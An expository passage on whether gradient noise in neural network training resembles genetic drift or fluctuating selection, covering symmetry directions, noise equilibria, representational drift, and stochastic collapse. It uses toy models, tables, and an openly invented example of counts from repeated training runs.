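A model with two parameters shows why this matters. Suppose it outputs (a + b)·x, x is always 1, and the target is 3 for half of the examples and 5 for the other half. The average squared error is lowest when a + b = 4. At that point, an example with a target of 5 pushes a and b up by the same amount, and an example with a target of 3 pushes both down by the same amount, so SGD never changes the difference between them. If a run starts at a = 4 and b = 0, a will always be exactly 4 more than b, however noisy the batches are. In the mutating network, the difference would typically change by about 1.4 over 10,000 steps if σ = 0.01 and the network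 accepted nearly all mutations.

The contrast is even sharper in the model a·b·x, where SGD stops when it reaches ab = 4 but the mutating network would keep wandering along the curve of solutions. The network behaves like a very small population moving through a neutral set, so it is a better model of drift than SGD. But its rule for accepting mutations differs from Kimura's, because it accepts neutral and beneficial mutations equally often, whereas in a population a beneficial mutation is more likely to spread than a neutral one.

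### Batches as changing environments

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) asks what an optimiser would need to be a faithful simulation of evolution. Grimmer considers a very large asexual population whose genotypes are lists of numbers, like the parameters of a network, and follows a cluster of similar individuals whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve. In each generation, selection moves the cluster's average by its variance times the slope of log fitness, and mutation then widens the cluster. The selection step is the same as gradient descent, except that it increases fitness instead of lowering loss. The cluster's variance is the learning rate, so a cluster without variation would not respond to selection.

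Grimmer also lets the fitness function change at random between generations, which makes the climb stochastic. One generation of birds might grow up in a desert, the next in a swamp and the next in a city, each with different predators. Biologists call this fluctuating selection, meaning change caused by fitness differences that vary at random from one generation to the next. Batches play the same role in training, because each batch defines a slightly different loss and the network moves to lower that loss. Grimmer's equations have a separate term for drift, and ordinary SGD has no such term.

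The difference between fluctuating selection and drift is easy to see in a population with two variants. Drift changes the frequency p of one variant with a variance of p(1 − p)/2N per generation. For fluctuating selection, suppose that the variant's fitness is 1 + s and the alternative's is 1, where s averages zero over the generations and has a standard deviation of σ_s. In a single generation, p becomes p(1 + s)/(1 + ps), which is a change of about s·p(1 − p). The variance of that change is σ_s²p²(1 − p)². With σ_s = 0.01, the two formulas give these values:

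| Situation | Variance from drift | Variance from fluctuating selection |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, N = 10,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.00000625 |
| p = 0.5, N = 1,000,000 | 0.000000125 | 0.00000625 |
| p = 0.01, N = 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.00000001 |
| p = 0.5, N = 10,000, variants equal in every environment | 0.0000125 | 0 |

In the first row the two effects are of similar size, with typical changes of 0.35 and 0.25 percentage points. A biologist who saw only the frequencies would have trouble telling them apart. Making the population 100 times larger cuts the variance from drift by a factor of 100 but does not change fluctuating selection. Drift is far more important for rare variants.

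The last row shows the difference most relevant to neutral features. If two variants are equally fit in every environment, s is always zero and fluctuating selection cannot favour either, but drift still changes their frequencies as much as before. SGD behaves like fluctuating selection. When two parameter settings have the same loss on every example, no batch favours one over the other, and gradient noise vanishes along the symmetry directions that connect them. When their losses differ on individual examples and match only on average, some batches favour one setting and some the other.

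Genetic drift acts on a variant whether it is neutral in every environment or only on average, so biologists rarely need to specify which they mean. The distinction matters for gradient noise, which can move a network's parameters in a direction that is neutral only on average over the training examples, but not in one that is neutral for every example.

Larger batches reduce gradient noise in the same way that larger populations reduce drift, but this does not establish that batch size is the counterpart of population size, because fluctuating selection would produce the same relationship. Under fluctuating selection, a batch would correspond to a set of environments that the whole population meets in one generation. If single examples favour a variant by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average over 64 independent examples has a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance is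 inversely proportional to batch size, just as the variance due to drift is inversely proportional to population size. An experiment in which smaller batches lead to more varied networks would therefore not show that the variation came from drift.

Random environments do add to drift when each individual draws its own environment, independently of the others, and draws a new one every generation. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) models this case. Chance differences in environment then add to chance differences in reproduction. Under strong selection and rare mutation, the effective population size falls to about N/(1 + V/f²), where f is a genotype's average fitness and V is the variance of its fitness across environments. If half of the individuals have a fitness of 1.5 and half have 0.5, purely because of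 the environments they drew, a population of 10,000 drifts like one of 8,000. The effective size falls even when the variants respond identically to every environment.

In simulations with 128 individuals and 100 fitness landscapes, the extra noise also made generalists more common. These genotypes do moderately well on all landscapes, while specialists have higher average fitness that varies more between landscapes. Ferretti and colleagues compare their model to a variant of batch training, and the comparison is fair if many networks each receive a separate batch. An ordinary training run has one network and one batch at a time. This is like a whole population moving together from one environment to another, which the researchers explicitly distinguish from their model.

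### What SGD would need in order to drift

In Grimmer's model, mutation widens the cluster in every generation, but the equations work only while the cluster stays narrow. Grimmer therefore divides it into narrower clusters, picks one at random and follows only its descendants. Drift is the random shift in the average that results, because the chosen cluster's average usually differs slightly from that of the whole.

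The size of the shift follows from a property of bell curves. If people's heights have a variance of 50 square centimetres, one can divide the people into groups that each have a variance of 30, and the averages of the groups will then have a variance of 20. Whatever variance the division removes from within a group reappears as differences between groups. If w² is the variance of the random shift, μ² the variance that mutation adds in each generation, and σ² the cluster's variance, then

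w² = μ² − (change in σ²)

Grimmer calls this the noise relation. Because σ² is also the learning rate, the relation gives the amount of noise a simulation needs at every step. With μ² = 0.0001 and a constant learning rate, the noise has a variance of 0.0001. If the learning rate falls by 0.00005 in one step, the variance rises to 0.00015. If the learning rate increases by 0.0001, the variance is zero. The learning rate cannot increase by more than that in one step, because a variance cannot be negative.

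Ordinary SGD has no added noise, so at a constant learning rate it satisfies the relation only if there is no mutation. With a falling learning rate, which is common in practice, it cannot satisfy the relation. Grimmer's conclusion that SGD is compatible with evolution is about SGD with this added noise.

Adding the noise can overwhelm selection. Grimmer tested this on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisers with a narrow, curved ridge leading to a peak. The ridge is so steep on both sides that the learning rate had to be about 0.000003, while mutation added a variance of 0.0001 per step. Selection had almost no effect on the lineage, which mostly wandered at random.

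This differs from Kimura's drift, in which chance eliminates variants from a finite population. Grimmer's total population is effectively infinite and changes deterministically, so drift appears only when one follows a single line of descent. This is why N does not appear in the noise relation. Grimmer writes that genetic drift "must look exactly like this", but that holds for lineages within such a population and does not replace p(1 − p)/2N for finite populations.

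A thought experiment shows what the two perspectives have in common. Imagine a maze in a space of two genes. Fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors and zero at the walls, and the only exit leads to a region of higher fitness. The population starts in a far corner. Grimmer follows a lineage by picking clusters at random, and that lineage will almost certainly wander out eventually. A lineage followed by always picking the cluster at the mode, the most common genotype, stays where it is because the corridors have no fitness differences for selection to act on. The population as a whole still gets out without any drift, because mutation keeps spreading it along the corridors until some of its members reach the exit.

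Grimmer turns this into a test. Selection is enough to explain a trait that reliably appears in lineages followed at their mode. If the trait appears only in lineages followed at random, drift must have been essential.

The equation for a lineage followed at its mode has no noise term, so it is the equation of ordinary SGD. On a perfectly flat floor, SGD would also stay where it was. If the floor were flat only on average, with batches that sloped in different directions, SGD could wander through the maze without any drift. A test for neural networks would therefore have to vary the batches and the added noise separately:

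| | No added noise | Noise that satisfies Grimmer's relation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set at every step | Constant selection | Constant selection and drift |
| Random batches | Fluctuating selection | Fluctuating selection and drift |

All four versions should start from the same initial parameters, so that a founder effect can't explain the differences between them. A feature that appears with random batches but not with the whole training set would be evidence for fluctuating selection. An explanation of ordinary SGD can't rely on a feature that appears only in the right-hand column, because ordinary SGD is in the left-hand column.

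Momentum is another possible cause of neutral change in networks trained with Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers. It makes each step partly continue in the direction of recent steps, so a network can keep moving across flat regions of the loss landscape where neither selection nor drift is acting. Grimmer regards this as impossible in evolution and replaces momentum with a term that only amplifies an existing slope.

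### What counts as drift

Biologists have disagreed about whether fluctuating selection is a kind of drift. In a 1947 study of the scarlet tiger moth, Fisher and E. B. Ford argued that year-to-year fluctuations in gene frequencies were too large for drift and no larger in small populations than in big ones, so selection must be responsible. Wright replied that they had no population sizes for the years with the largest changes, and that the populations might have shrunk in those years, making drift stronger. He also pointed out that fluctuating selection could produce the same pattern.

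According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, Wright came to count random fluctuations in selection as a type of drift. Arthur Cain and John Currey objected in 1963 that grouping such different processes together would prevent a proper analysis of real cases. They proposed the term "sampling drift" for the narrower idea, and Wright later adopted it. Gradient noise would count as drift in Wright's broader sense. But the results in Kimura's theory would not necessarily apply to it, because they depend on random sampling of the variants themselves.

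Philosophers have since proposed more precise definitions. John Beatty describes drift as indiscriminate sampling, in which physical differences between organisms do not affect which of them become parents. A common illustration is a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. Roberta Millstein adds that drift is a kind of process and that one cannot identify it from the outcome alone. Heritable differences are causally relevant to reproductive success in selection but not in drift.

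Millstein (2006), in *Discussion of “Four Case Studies on Chance in Evolution”*, illustrates this with a graph of a gene's frequency rising and falling over generations. Either random sampling in a small population or selection in an environment that kept changing which variant was fitter could have produced the curve, and we cannot tell which from the curve itself.

On the definitions of Beatty and Millstein, gradient noise is selection in a randomly changing environment, not drift. SGD does involve indiscriminate sampling, since each batch is chosen without regard to how its examples will affect the network. But it samples training examples, not the parameter settings that correspond to variants. Once the batch is chosen, the differences between parameter settings are causally relevant, because the step moves toward settings with lower loss on that batch.

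Brandon, in *The Difference Between Selection and Drift*, replied that Millstein's definition leaves the vast majority of real biological cases unclassified. In most populations, physical differences have some effect on who reproduces, so few cases are purely indiscriminate. Brandon treats selection and drift as a single sampling process, in which selection is the part of the result that matches the expected differences in reproduction and drift is any deviation from them due to sampling error. Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew go further and define drift by outcome alone, as any divergence of births, deaths and reproduction from what fitness differences predict.

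These definitions fit the analogy better, but whether gradient noise counts as drift depends on which loss takes the place of fitness. If it is the average loss over the whole training set, every batch produces a deviation from the expected step, and gradient noise is drift. If it is the loss on the current batch, SGD takes exactly the step expected from that loss, and there is no drift. Both choices are defensible, and biologists face the same choice when they decide whether fitness means success in this year's weather or average success over many years.

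According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jessica Pfeifer proposes that drift comes from the factors that a description of the environment leaves out. On this view, researchers can call the effects of the order of the training examples drift if they ignore that order, or selection if they have recorded it. Biologists can seldom recover such details, but in training, a record of the random seed is often enough to reproduce the order exactly.

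The choice of definition does not change the prediction in the last row of the variance table. Gradient noise cannot move a network between settings that perform identically on every example, whereas sampling drift can move a population between equivalent variants. The narrower definition keeps this difference clear. It also prevents researchers from borrowing formulas such as the fixation probability of 1/(2N), which does not apply to a single network because there is no population of copies in which a variant could become fixed.

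### Networks that form real populations

Sampling drift in the strict sense can occur in methods that maintain a population of networks. Many neuroevolution methods keep a group of networks, copy the more successful ones with mutations and discard others. Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, trains a group of networks in parallel by gradient descent. It periodically replaces the parameters of networks that perform badly with those of networks that perform well, then continues training them with slightly different settings.

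Suppose that 10 of 20 networks have an internal feature that doesn't affect their scores. If each round replaces all 20 with copies drawn at random from the previous 20, the feature's frequency typically changes by 11 percentage points per round. The same is true of a gene variant in a population of 10 animals, which carry 20 copies of the gene. On average, it takes about 28 rounds for either all or none of the networks to have the feature. Population-based training usually replaces only some of the networks at a time, which makes drift slower.

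Selection also acts in these populations, and it may affect neutral features more than drift does. When other networks copy a successful one, they copy everything, including features that had nothing to do with its success. John Gillespie called the same effect on a chromosome "genetic draft", because chance determines which neutral variant is next to a useful mutation. Millstein notes that draft can reduce variation much as drift does, although the process is different. Networks that copy all their parameters at once have no recombination to limit this effect, so all of a single successful network's neutral features can spread through the whole population.

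Researchers could separate drift from draft by adding a control group in which copying does not depend on the scores. In that group, a feature could take over only by drift or through changes that gradient descent makes within each network. If neutral features take over much faster when copying depends on the scores, draft probably explains the difference.

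## Movement along directions that do not change the loss

Gradient noise never pushes a network directly along a symmetry direction, because moving along it doesn't change the loss on any example. Networks still move along these directions, because training steps have a finite length and their small side effects add up. Usually a network moves steadily toward one particular solution, whereas genetic drift would make it wander at random. Under other conditions it does wander at random, or stops moving altogether.

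### Pushes at right angles

The model a·b·x is small enough to work out completely. In this example, the input is always 1, the target is 3 for half of the examples and 5 for the other half, and the loss on each example is half its squared error. The average loss is lowest when ab = 4. The derivative of an example's loss is gb with respect to a and ga with respect to b, where g = ab − target is the example's error. On the curve of solutions ab = 4, g is +1 for examples with target 3 and −1 for those with target 5, so the two groups keep pushing the parameters in opposite directions.

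At the solution (4, 1), every push either raises both parameters or lowers both, changing b four times as much as a. To stay on the curve, the model would have to raise one parameter and lower the other, starting in the direction (4, −1). That direction is at right angles to every push, since 4 × 1 − 1 × 4 = 0. A batch's push is the average of its examples' pushes, so it has no component along the curve either.

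In large networks, the noise in stochastic gradient descent gives no push in many directions, and symmetry is only one reason. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) point out in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that the number of dimensions the noise spans at any one point is at most one less than the number of training examples. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, at least 950,001 dimensions get no random push, although these dimensions change as the network moves.

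### How finite steps restore balance

If the steps were infinitely small, a² and b² would always change at the same rate, −2gab, so the imbalance a² − b² would never change, which is called a conservation law. A model that starts at (4, 0) has an imbalance of 16, so it would stop at about (4.12, 0.97), where ab = 4 and the imbalance is still 16. The starting point would determine the solution, which is a founder effect.

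A real step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. The new imbalance is

(a − ηgb)² − (b − ηga)² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

because the two terms in 2ηgab cancel. Only the square of g remains, so steps in opposite directions don't undo each other's effect on the imbalance. Each of them shrinks it slightly. With η = 0.01 and g² averaging about 1, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per step:

| Steps | Imbalance | a | b |
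|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.83 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 2.76 | 1.45 |
| 46,000 | 0.15 | 2.02 | 1.98 |

Tracking a² and b² separately shows why. Besides the part that cancels, each step adds η²g²b² to a² and η²g²a² to b². At (4, 1), this adds 16 times as much to b² as to a². The loss keeps pulling ab back to 4, so a has to fall as b rises, until the two are equal.

This does not resemble drift, because runs that use the examples in different orders follow nearly the same path, and the spread between them does not grow with time. The founder effect also disappears, except that the initial sign of a + b still determines which solution a model reaches. Each step multiplies this sum by 1 − ηg, so with small steps it keeps its sign. Models that start with a positive sum end near (2, 2), and those that start with a negative sum end near (−2, −2).

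Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a general version of this result for networks in which scaling up one group of weights and scaling down another can leave every example's loss unchanged. They also trained the two-parameter model. Gradient descent without noise kept the imbalance constant, SGD reduced it to zero, and gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in every direction made it wander without limit. Like the random mutations in Whitelam and colleagues' neuroevolution, this added noise does push the weights along the curve.

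### How long it takes

The rate of balancing depends on the square of the learning rate. At η = 0.001, the model would need 4.6 million steps to lose 99% of its imbalance. Larger batches also slow balancing, because the errors of different examples partly cancel. With batches of 64 independent examples and η = 0.01, g² averages 1/64, so the same change takes about 2.9 million steps.

*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), a study of conservation laws in modern architectures, concludes that SGD approximately obeys them, with an error that grows as the squared step size times the number of steps. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) call explanations that rely on these laws questionable outside the toy case of infinitely small steps. In the a·b model, the first view holds early in training and the second holds later, since the imbalance shrinks by only about 10% in the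 first 1,000 steps but by 99% in 46,000. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports experiments in which the conserved quantities changed by less than 0.003% when steps were very small, and the change grew as a power of the learning rate.

Weight decay can also restore balance. If it shrinks each weight by 0.0001 of its value per step, it shrinks the imbalance by about 0.0002 of its value per step, twice as fast as the noise does in the table above. So a balanced network is not by itself evidence that gradient noise balanced it. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) gives equations that include weight decay, momentum, noise and step size together, and tests them on large networks. For VGG-16, an image classifier, the equations describe how 12,751 separate combinations of parameters change during training.

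### When every example is fitted exactly

Suppose instead that every target is 4, so all movement stops once ab = 4. A model that starts at (4, 0) with η = 0.01 reaches ab = 4 so quickly that its imbalance shrinks by only about 0.5%. Further training does not change the imbalance, so the solution still depends on where the model started, and a founder effect explains which solution it learns.

Very large steps are an exception, because they can keep the error from vanishing. The steepness of the loss across the curve of solutions is a² + b², which is 17 at (4, 1). Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if η times the steepness is at most 2. With η = 0.15 the product is 2.55, so the model jumps back and forth across the curve. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, show that this oscillation shrinks the imbalance.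 By their formula, a run that settles with η = 0.15 must have an imbalance of at most 10.7, as at (3.46, 1.15). Once the oscillation stops, the imbalance stays fixed, usually at a nonzero value.

In *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026), which studies similar small models, noisy targets keep drawing the model toward balance even when the steps are small enough for it to settle.

How often large networks fit their training data exactly depends partly on scale. A small classifier can label every training image correctly, and its error signals then shrink toward zero. The same words can continue in many ways, so a language model cannot predict every next word.

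### When examples disagree

Training on single examples can move a network along a flat direction if that direction is not a symmetry direction, and these moves can add up to a random walk. Suppose a model outputs the same number c for every input, and its loss is the mean absolute error. Half of the targets are 0 and half are 100. The loss is 50 for every c between 0 and 100, because raising c by 1 increases the error by 1 on half of the examples and reduces it by 1 on the other half. Each example's own loss therefore has a slope of +1 or −1 in c, even though the average slope is zero.

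With η = 0.01 and one example per step, SGD moves c up or down by 0.01 at random. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 1 after 10,000 steps and 10 after a million. Across many runs, the average c stays at its starting value while the spread grows, as the frequencies of a neutral variant spread out across separate populations. Batches of 64 would cut the spread to an eighth, and using the whole training set at every step would remove it. This random walk looks much like Kimura's drift, although its cause is fluctuating selection.

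Such directions are fragile, because the slopes have to cancel everywhere along them. If the loss curves upward even slightly, with curvature k, the spread stops growing at about √(η/2k). With k = 0.005, this limit is 1, and the curvature takes about 1/(ηk), or 20,000 steps, to have a noticeable effect. A much shorter run would look the same as one along a perfectly flat direction. This suggests a counterpart to Kimura's 4Ns for small differences in loss. One could call a direction nearly flat when ηk times the number of training steps is well below 1.

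### Noise equilibria

The balancing of a and b is a special case of a theorem in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The theorem applies whenever one can keep stretching some combinations of parameters, and usually shrinking others, without changing the loss on any example. According to the theorem, each such symmetry direction has exactly one point, called a noise equilibrium, where the effects of gradient noise cancel, and SGD tends to move toward it.

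There is only one such point because scaling up a group of weights weakens the noise in that group. In the a·b model, the slope is gb for a and ga for b. Moving along the curve toward larger a and smaller b therefore steadily weakens the noise in a and strengthens the noise in b, so the two can be equal at only one point.

The theorem requires the symmetry to hold for each example, not just for the average. Some gradient noise must also remain, so the theorem does not determine which solution the network reaches when it fits every example exactly. Ziyin and colleagues consider that case irrelevant to large language models, which are trained on far more text than they could fit. With steps of finite size, the theorem describes the average movement, and individual runs can fluctuate around it.

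The equilibrium can also lie at infinity. Many networks normalise their signals, so multiplying a set of weights by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. Each gradient step is then at right angles to the vector of those weights, which makes the vector longer. For example, if the vector has length 3 and the step has length 0.4, the new length is √(9 + 0.16), or about 3.03. Without weight decay, the weights can therefore only grow.

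To test the theorem, the researchers trained a two-layer linear network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 30 outputs to copy its input, with random noise added to the targets. The theorem gives quantities that should all be zero at equilibrium. Under SGD, these quantities moved close to zero and then fluctuated slightly. Gradient descent on the whole training set started from the same parameters but ended more than ten times as far from the predicted solution as SGD. In further runs, SGD approached the equilibrium across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and network sizes.

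Equal noise can still leave the layers with unequal weights. If the inputs are all alike and so is the noise in the outputs, a network with twice as many outputs as inputs should end with a sum of squared weights twice as large in its second layer as in its first. Weight decay would instead make the two sums equal, so noise and weight decay can favour different solutions.

The theorem is exact only for networks with exact symmetries, but the same group found similar behaviour in a network of tanh neurons, which lacks the stretching symmetry. The network learned to copy 40 numbers, one of which had five times as much noise in its target as the others. After 10,000 steps of SGD, its hidden layer matched the theorem's prediction well, while full-batch gradient descent produced a completely different one. Gradient noise can therefore affect how a network represents its inputs, as well as the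 sizes of its weights.

### Rotations and representational drift

In a linear network, one can rotate the pattern of activity in the hidden layer and turn the outgoing weights to match without changing the output. This symmetry has no preferred point, because rotation leaves the overall size of the weights unchanged and so creates no imbalance for noise to correct.

Movement along directions that do not change the loss matters to neuroscientists, who have found that the brain's response to a stimulus can change over days while the animal performs as well as before, which they call representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as change that does not return to an average value and does not affect performance. In one study of the piriform cortex, a part of the brain that processes smells, responses to familiar smells changed more slowly than responses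 to unfamiliar ones.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, asked whether gradient noise could cause representations to drift. They trained a linear network to reproduce its inputs, using weight decay and one example at a time. After the loss had settled, noise kept pushing the parameters off the set of best solutions, and the loss kept pulling them back. For normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, their formula gives a typical hidden response length of 0.95, with fluctuations of about 0.007. The fluctuations in their simulations closely matched the formula.

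No restoring force acted on movement along the set of solutions, so the hidden responses rotated in a random walk. No single example pushes the network in the direction of a rotation, but successive noisy steps can combine to produce one, much as a driver can shift a car sideways into a parking space through moves that are never sideways. A step taken at an exact solution causes no rotation, and the effect grows in proportion to how far earlier steps have displaced the network. The variance of the walk after a given number of steps is therefore proportional to the cube of the learning rate, so halving the rate makes the variance eight times smaller.

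This result is an exception to the steady movement in the a·b model. The network takes a random walk among settings that have the same loss on every example, which direct pushes alone could not produce. The walk still depends on leftover error. Without weight decay, the network could copy every input exactly, so the noise would vanish and the rotation would stop.

The walk was slower for an input that the network saw more often, as in the experiments on smell. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) reports that some effects of the data on this kind of drift hold across several networks and learning rules, and differ from the effects of other sources of noise. These differences could help identify the cause of drift in brains, where researchers can't switch off one source of noise at a time.

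### Entropic forces

*Neural Thermodynamics* describes the steady pushes in another way. SGD with finite steps behaves approximately as if it took infinitely small steps on a modified loss, equal to the ordinary loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. In the a·b model with one example per batch, the squared length is g²(a² + b²). With η = 0.01 and g² = 1, the extra term is 0.0425 at (4, 1) and 0.02 at the balanced solution (2, 2), where it is lowest on the whole curve.

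Ziyin and colleagues call the push from this extra term an entropic force, the physicists' name for a force that comes from a system's statistical behaviour rather than its energy. This idea differs from the volume argument of Louis's group, which concerns how many parameter settings compute a function. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a continuous symmetry can survive in the modified loss only if it keeps the total length of the parameters constant, as rotations do. Discrete symmetries such as swapping two neurons also survive, so noise cannot determine which neuron does which job.

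The theory has been used to explain why separately trained networks often represent their inputs in similar ways. One measure of this similarity compares how strongly each network's responses to different inputs overlap. Suppose two hidden neurons respond to three inputs with the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third input's overlap with each of the other two is 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but raises the third input's overlap with the first to 100. Infinitely many changes of this kind leave the loss the same, so the loss gives no reason to expect two networks' representations to agree.

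The extra term in the modified loss does give a reason, because it selects among the distortions. Ziyin and colleagues prove that when two deep linear networks are trained on the same underlying task, every pair of hidden layers, one from each network, agrees perfectly at the minimum of the modified loss, apart from a rotation and an overall scale. This holds even if the networks have different depths and receive differently transformed inputs. In an experiment with six-layer networks and randomly transformed images of handwritten digits, the hidden layers of two separately trained networks became almost perfectly aligned.

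The proof assumes deep linear networks, noise in the targets and no weight decay. When weight decay rather than noise determines the solution, the networks no longer agree perfectly, and people usually train large models with weight decay. Two image models of different sizes had layers that were clearly similar but not identical. This similarity fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that both models learned useful features of the same images. The linear case is stronger evidence because all the competing solutions compute the same function, so usefulness can't explain why the networks agree.

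### Flatter solutions, but not always

Moving from (4, 1) to (2, 2) also makes the solution flatter. The steepness falls from 17 to 8, so an accidental change in a parameter does less damage. Several researchers have proved in more general settings that noise moves networks toward flatter solutions. Guy Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent with random noise in the labels acts as if it penalized total curvature, according to *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023). In 2022, Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora developed a general method for calculating this movement by following the nearest point on the set of solutions.

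The mechanism is roughly like a ball moving in a gorge. If something keeps knocking the ball from side to side, it climbs higher up the walls where the gorge is narrow than where it is wide. Where the walls gradually open out, they push the ball back and also slightly toward the wider part, so it moves along the gorge even if the floor is level.

However, whether SGD ends at a flat solution depends on the noise. Suppose a two-layer linear network learns to copy two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs. If the targets for both outputs are equally noisy, the formula in *Neural Thermodynamics* gives a total steepness of 8, the lowest possible value for this task. If the noise in one target has a hundredth of the variance of the other, the total steepness at equilibrium is 18.7, and it grows without limit as the noise becomes more uneven. SGD equalises the noise in the two layers,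 which leads to the flattest solution only for some data.

This weakens a popular explanation of why trained networks generalise, which is that SGD favours flat solutions and that these work better on new data. Flatness may be a side effect of balancing, which can also produce steep solutions.

### Collapse to simpler networks

Noise can also remove parts of a network. Chen and colleagues studied sets of parameter values that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are zero on every training example, so the weights stay at zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical.

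A random starting point is never exactly in such a set, but noise can draw the network toward one because the noise gets weaker as the network approaches. Suppose each step multiplies the distance to the set by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average distance across runs stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.75. After ten of each, it has fallen to less than 6% of its original value. The average stays the same only because a few runs go far away. In a talk on this work, *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, Ganguli (2023) compared the process to particles that jostle in a hot region and get stuck when they reach a cold one.

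The attraction can be strong enough to pull a parameter to a point where the loss is higher. In one example, the loss has two valleys with a hump between them, and the noise is zero at the top of the hump. When the noise elsewhere exceeds a threshold, the parameter ends up at the top. Collapse is therefore not always neutral, though it is when the neuron that disappears was contributing nothing to the fit, or when two neurons merge and one can do their job equally well.

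The researchers looked for collapse in two image classifiers. After 100,000 training steps in one and a million in the other, several layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. In VGG-16, the collapse began abruptly where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that it removes surplus capacity. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Under the theory, a smaller batch should act like a higher learning rate, but the effect of batch size was more complicated.

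Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent neurons kept falling. When the researchers then cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the networks that had spent longer at the high rate reached higher accuracy on new images. The loss of independent neurons had hardly affected the training loss but helped the networks classify new images, though the training process could not have favoured it for that reason.

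Collapse is the process in this section most like the loss of a variant from a population. Under fluctuating selection, a rare variant's frequency changes by an amount proportional to that frequency, so it too can dwindle even if it has no disadvantage on average. Collapse also works against constructive neutral evolution, because it removes spare parts.

### Was the feature neutral after all?

A good counterargument in favor of selection is that if noise reliably moves the model from (4, 1) to (2, 2), the two solutions were not neutral for the training process. We can write down the modified loss that the process lowers, and the balanced solution has a lower value of this loss.

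The reply is more than wordplay, because the balanced model does perform better during training. Noise keeps ab fluctuating around 4, and the fluctuations are larger where the loss is steeper. These fluctuations raise the average loss from 0.5 to about 0.546 near (4, 1), but only to about 0.521 near (2, 2). For a similar reason, the populations van Nimwegen and colleagues studied gather at genotypes that lose fewer offspring to mutation.

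But this advantage lasts only as long as the noise. If the learning rate falls to zero, the fluctuations disappear and both models have a loss of exactly 0.5. They also give the same output for every input. The choice between them was therefore always neutral, in the sense that it makes no difference to the loss on the training examples. The preference comes from how training moves the parameters, much as biased recombination spreads G and C through a genome without making the organism fitter.

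Drift does not explain the balanced solution, but an adaptationist explanation would still have to show that balance helps the network with its task. The preference for balance may instead come from the training process. Researchers can test this by changing the learning rate or the batch size while keeping the examples the same. If the preferred solution changes but the loss of each fixed solution does not, the preference comes from the training process.

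## What repeated training runs show

In the a·b·x model, researchers can use algebra to work out which solution training tends to reach. Most features of real networks are too complicated for that, but researchers can train the same network many times and count how often each solution appears.

### A hundred invented runs

Suppose a network can solve its task with either of two circuits that give the same loss. The starting parameters could determine which one it learns, as in a founder effect. The choice could also depend on chance during training, mainly the order of the examples. This is the closest counterpart to drift, although only a test with added noise, like Grimmer's, could distinguish it from fluctuating selection. Finally, something that every run shares, such as the architecture or the optimiser, could favour one circuit.

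To separate these causes, a researcher could pick four initialisations and train each of them with the same 25 data orders. These invented counts show how many of the 25 runs would end with circuit A:

| Initialisation | Founder effect | Chance during training | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 23 |
| 3 | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 23 |
| All 100 runs | 50 | 50 | 95 |

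The first two cases have the same total. A researcher who changed the initialisation and the data order together in every run would see an even split in both cases and could not tell which cause produced it. The counts in the middle column vary no more than coin tosses would, since 25 tosses give between 8 and 17 heads about 96% of the time.

Four initialisations are too few to rule out a founder effect. If the initialisation determines which of two equally likely circuits a network learns, all four will lead to the same circuit one time in eight, and the result will look like a shared bias. With ten initialisations, that happens one time in 512.

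The outcome can also depend on the specific combination of initialisation and data order. Yang and Park, whose 278 small transformers generalised differently after fine-tuning (further training on a new task), combined the initialisations from ten runs with the data orders from those runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initialisation would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initialisations. In a table like the one above, this effect would look like chance during training, even though repeating the same combination should give the same network.

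Before counting two networks as different, a researcher also has to rule out that they differ only by a symmetry. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that separately trained transformers compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a random rotation. Two such networks look unrelated when compared number by number, but a single rotation, fitted on one batch, was enough to make tools for reading and steering one model work on another. The claim that they compute the same function is too strong for separately trained language models, though, because they often answer questions differently.

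### When runs part ways

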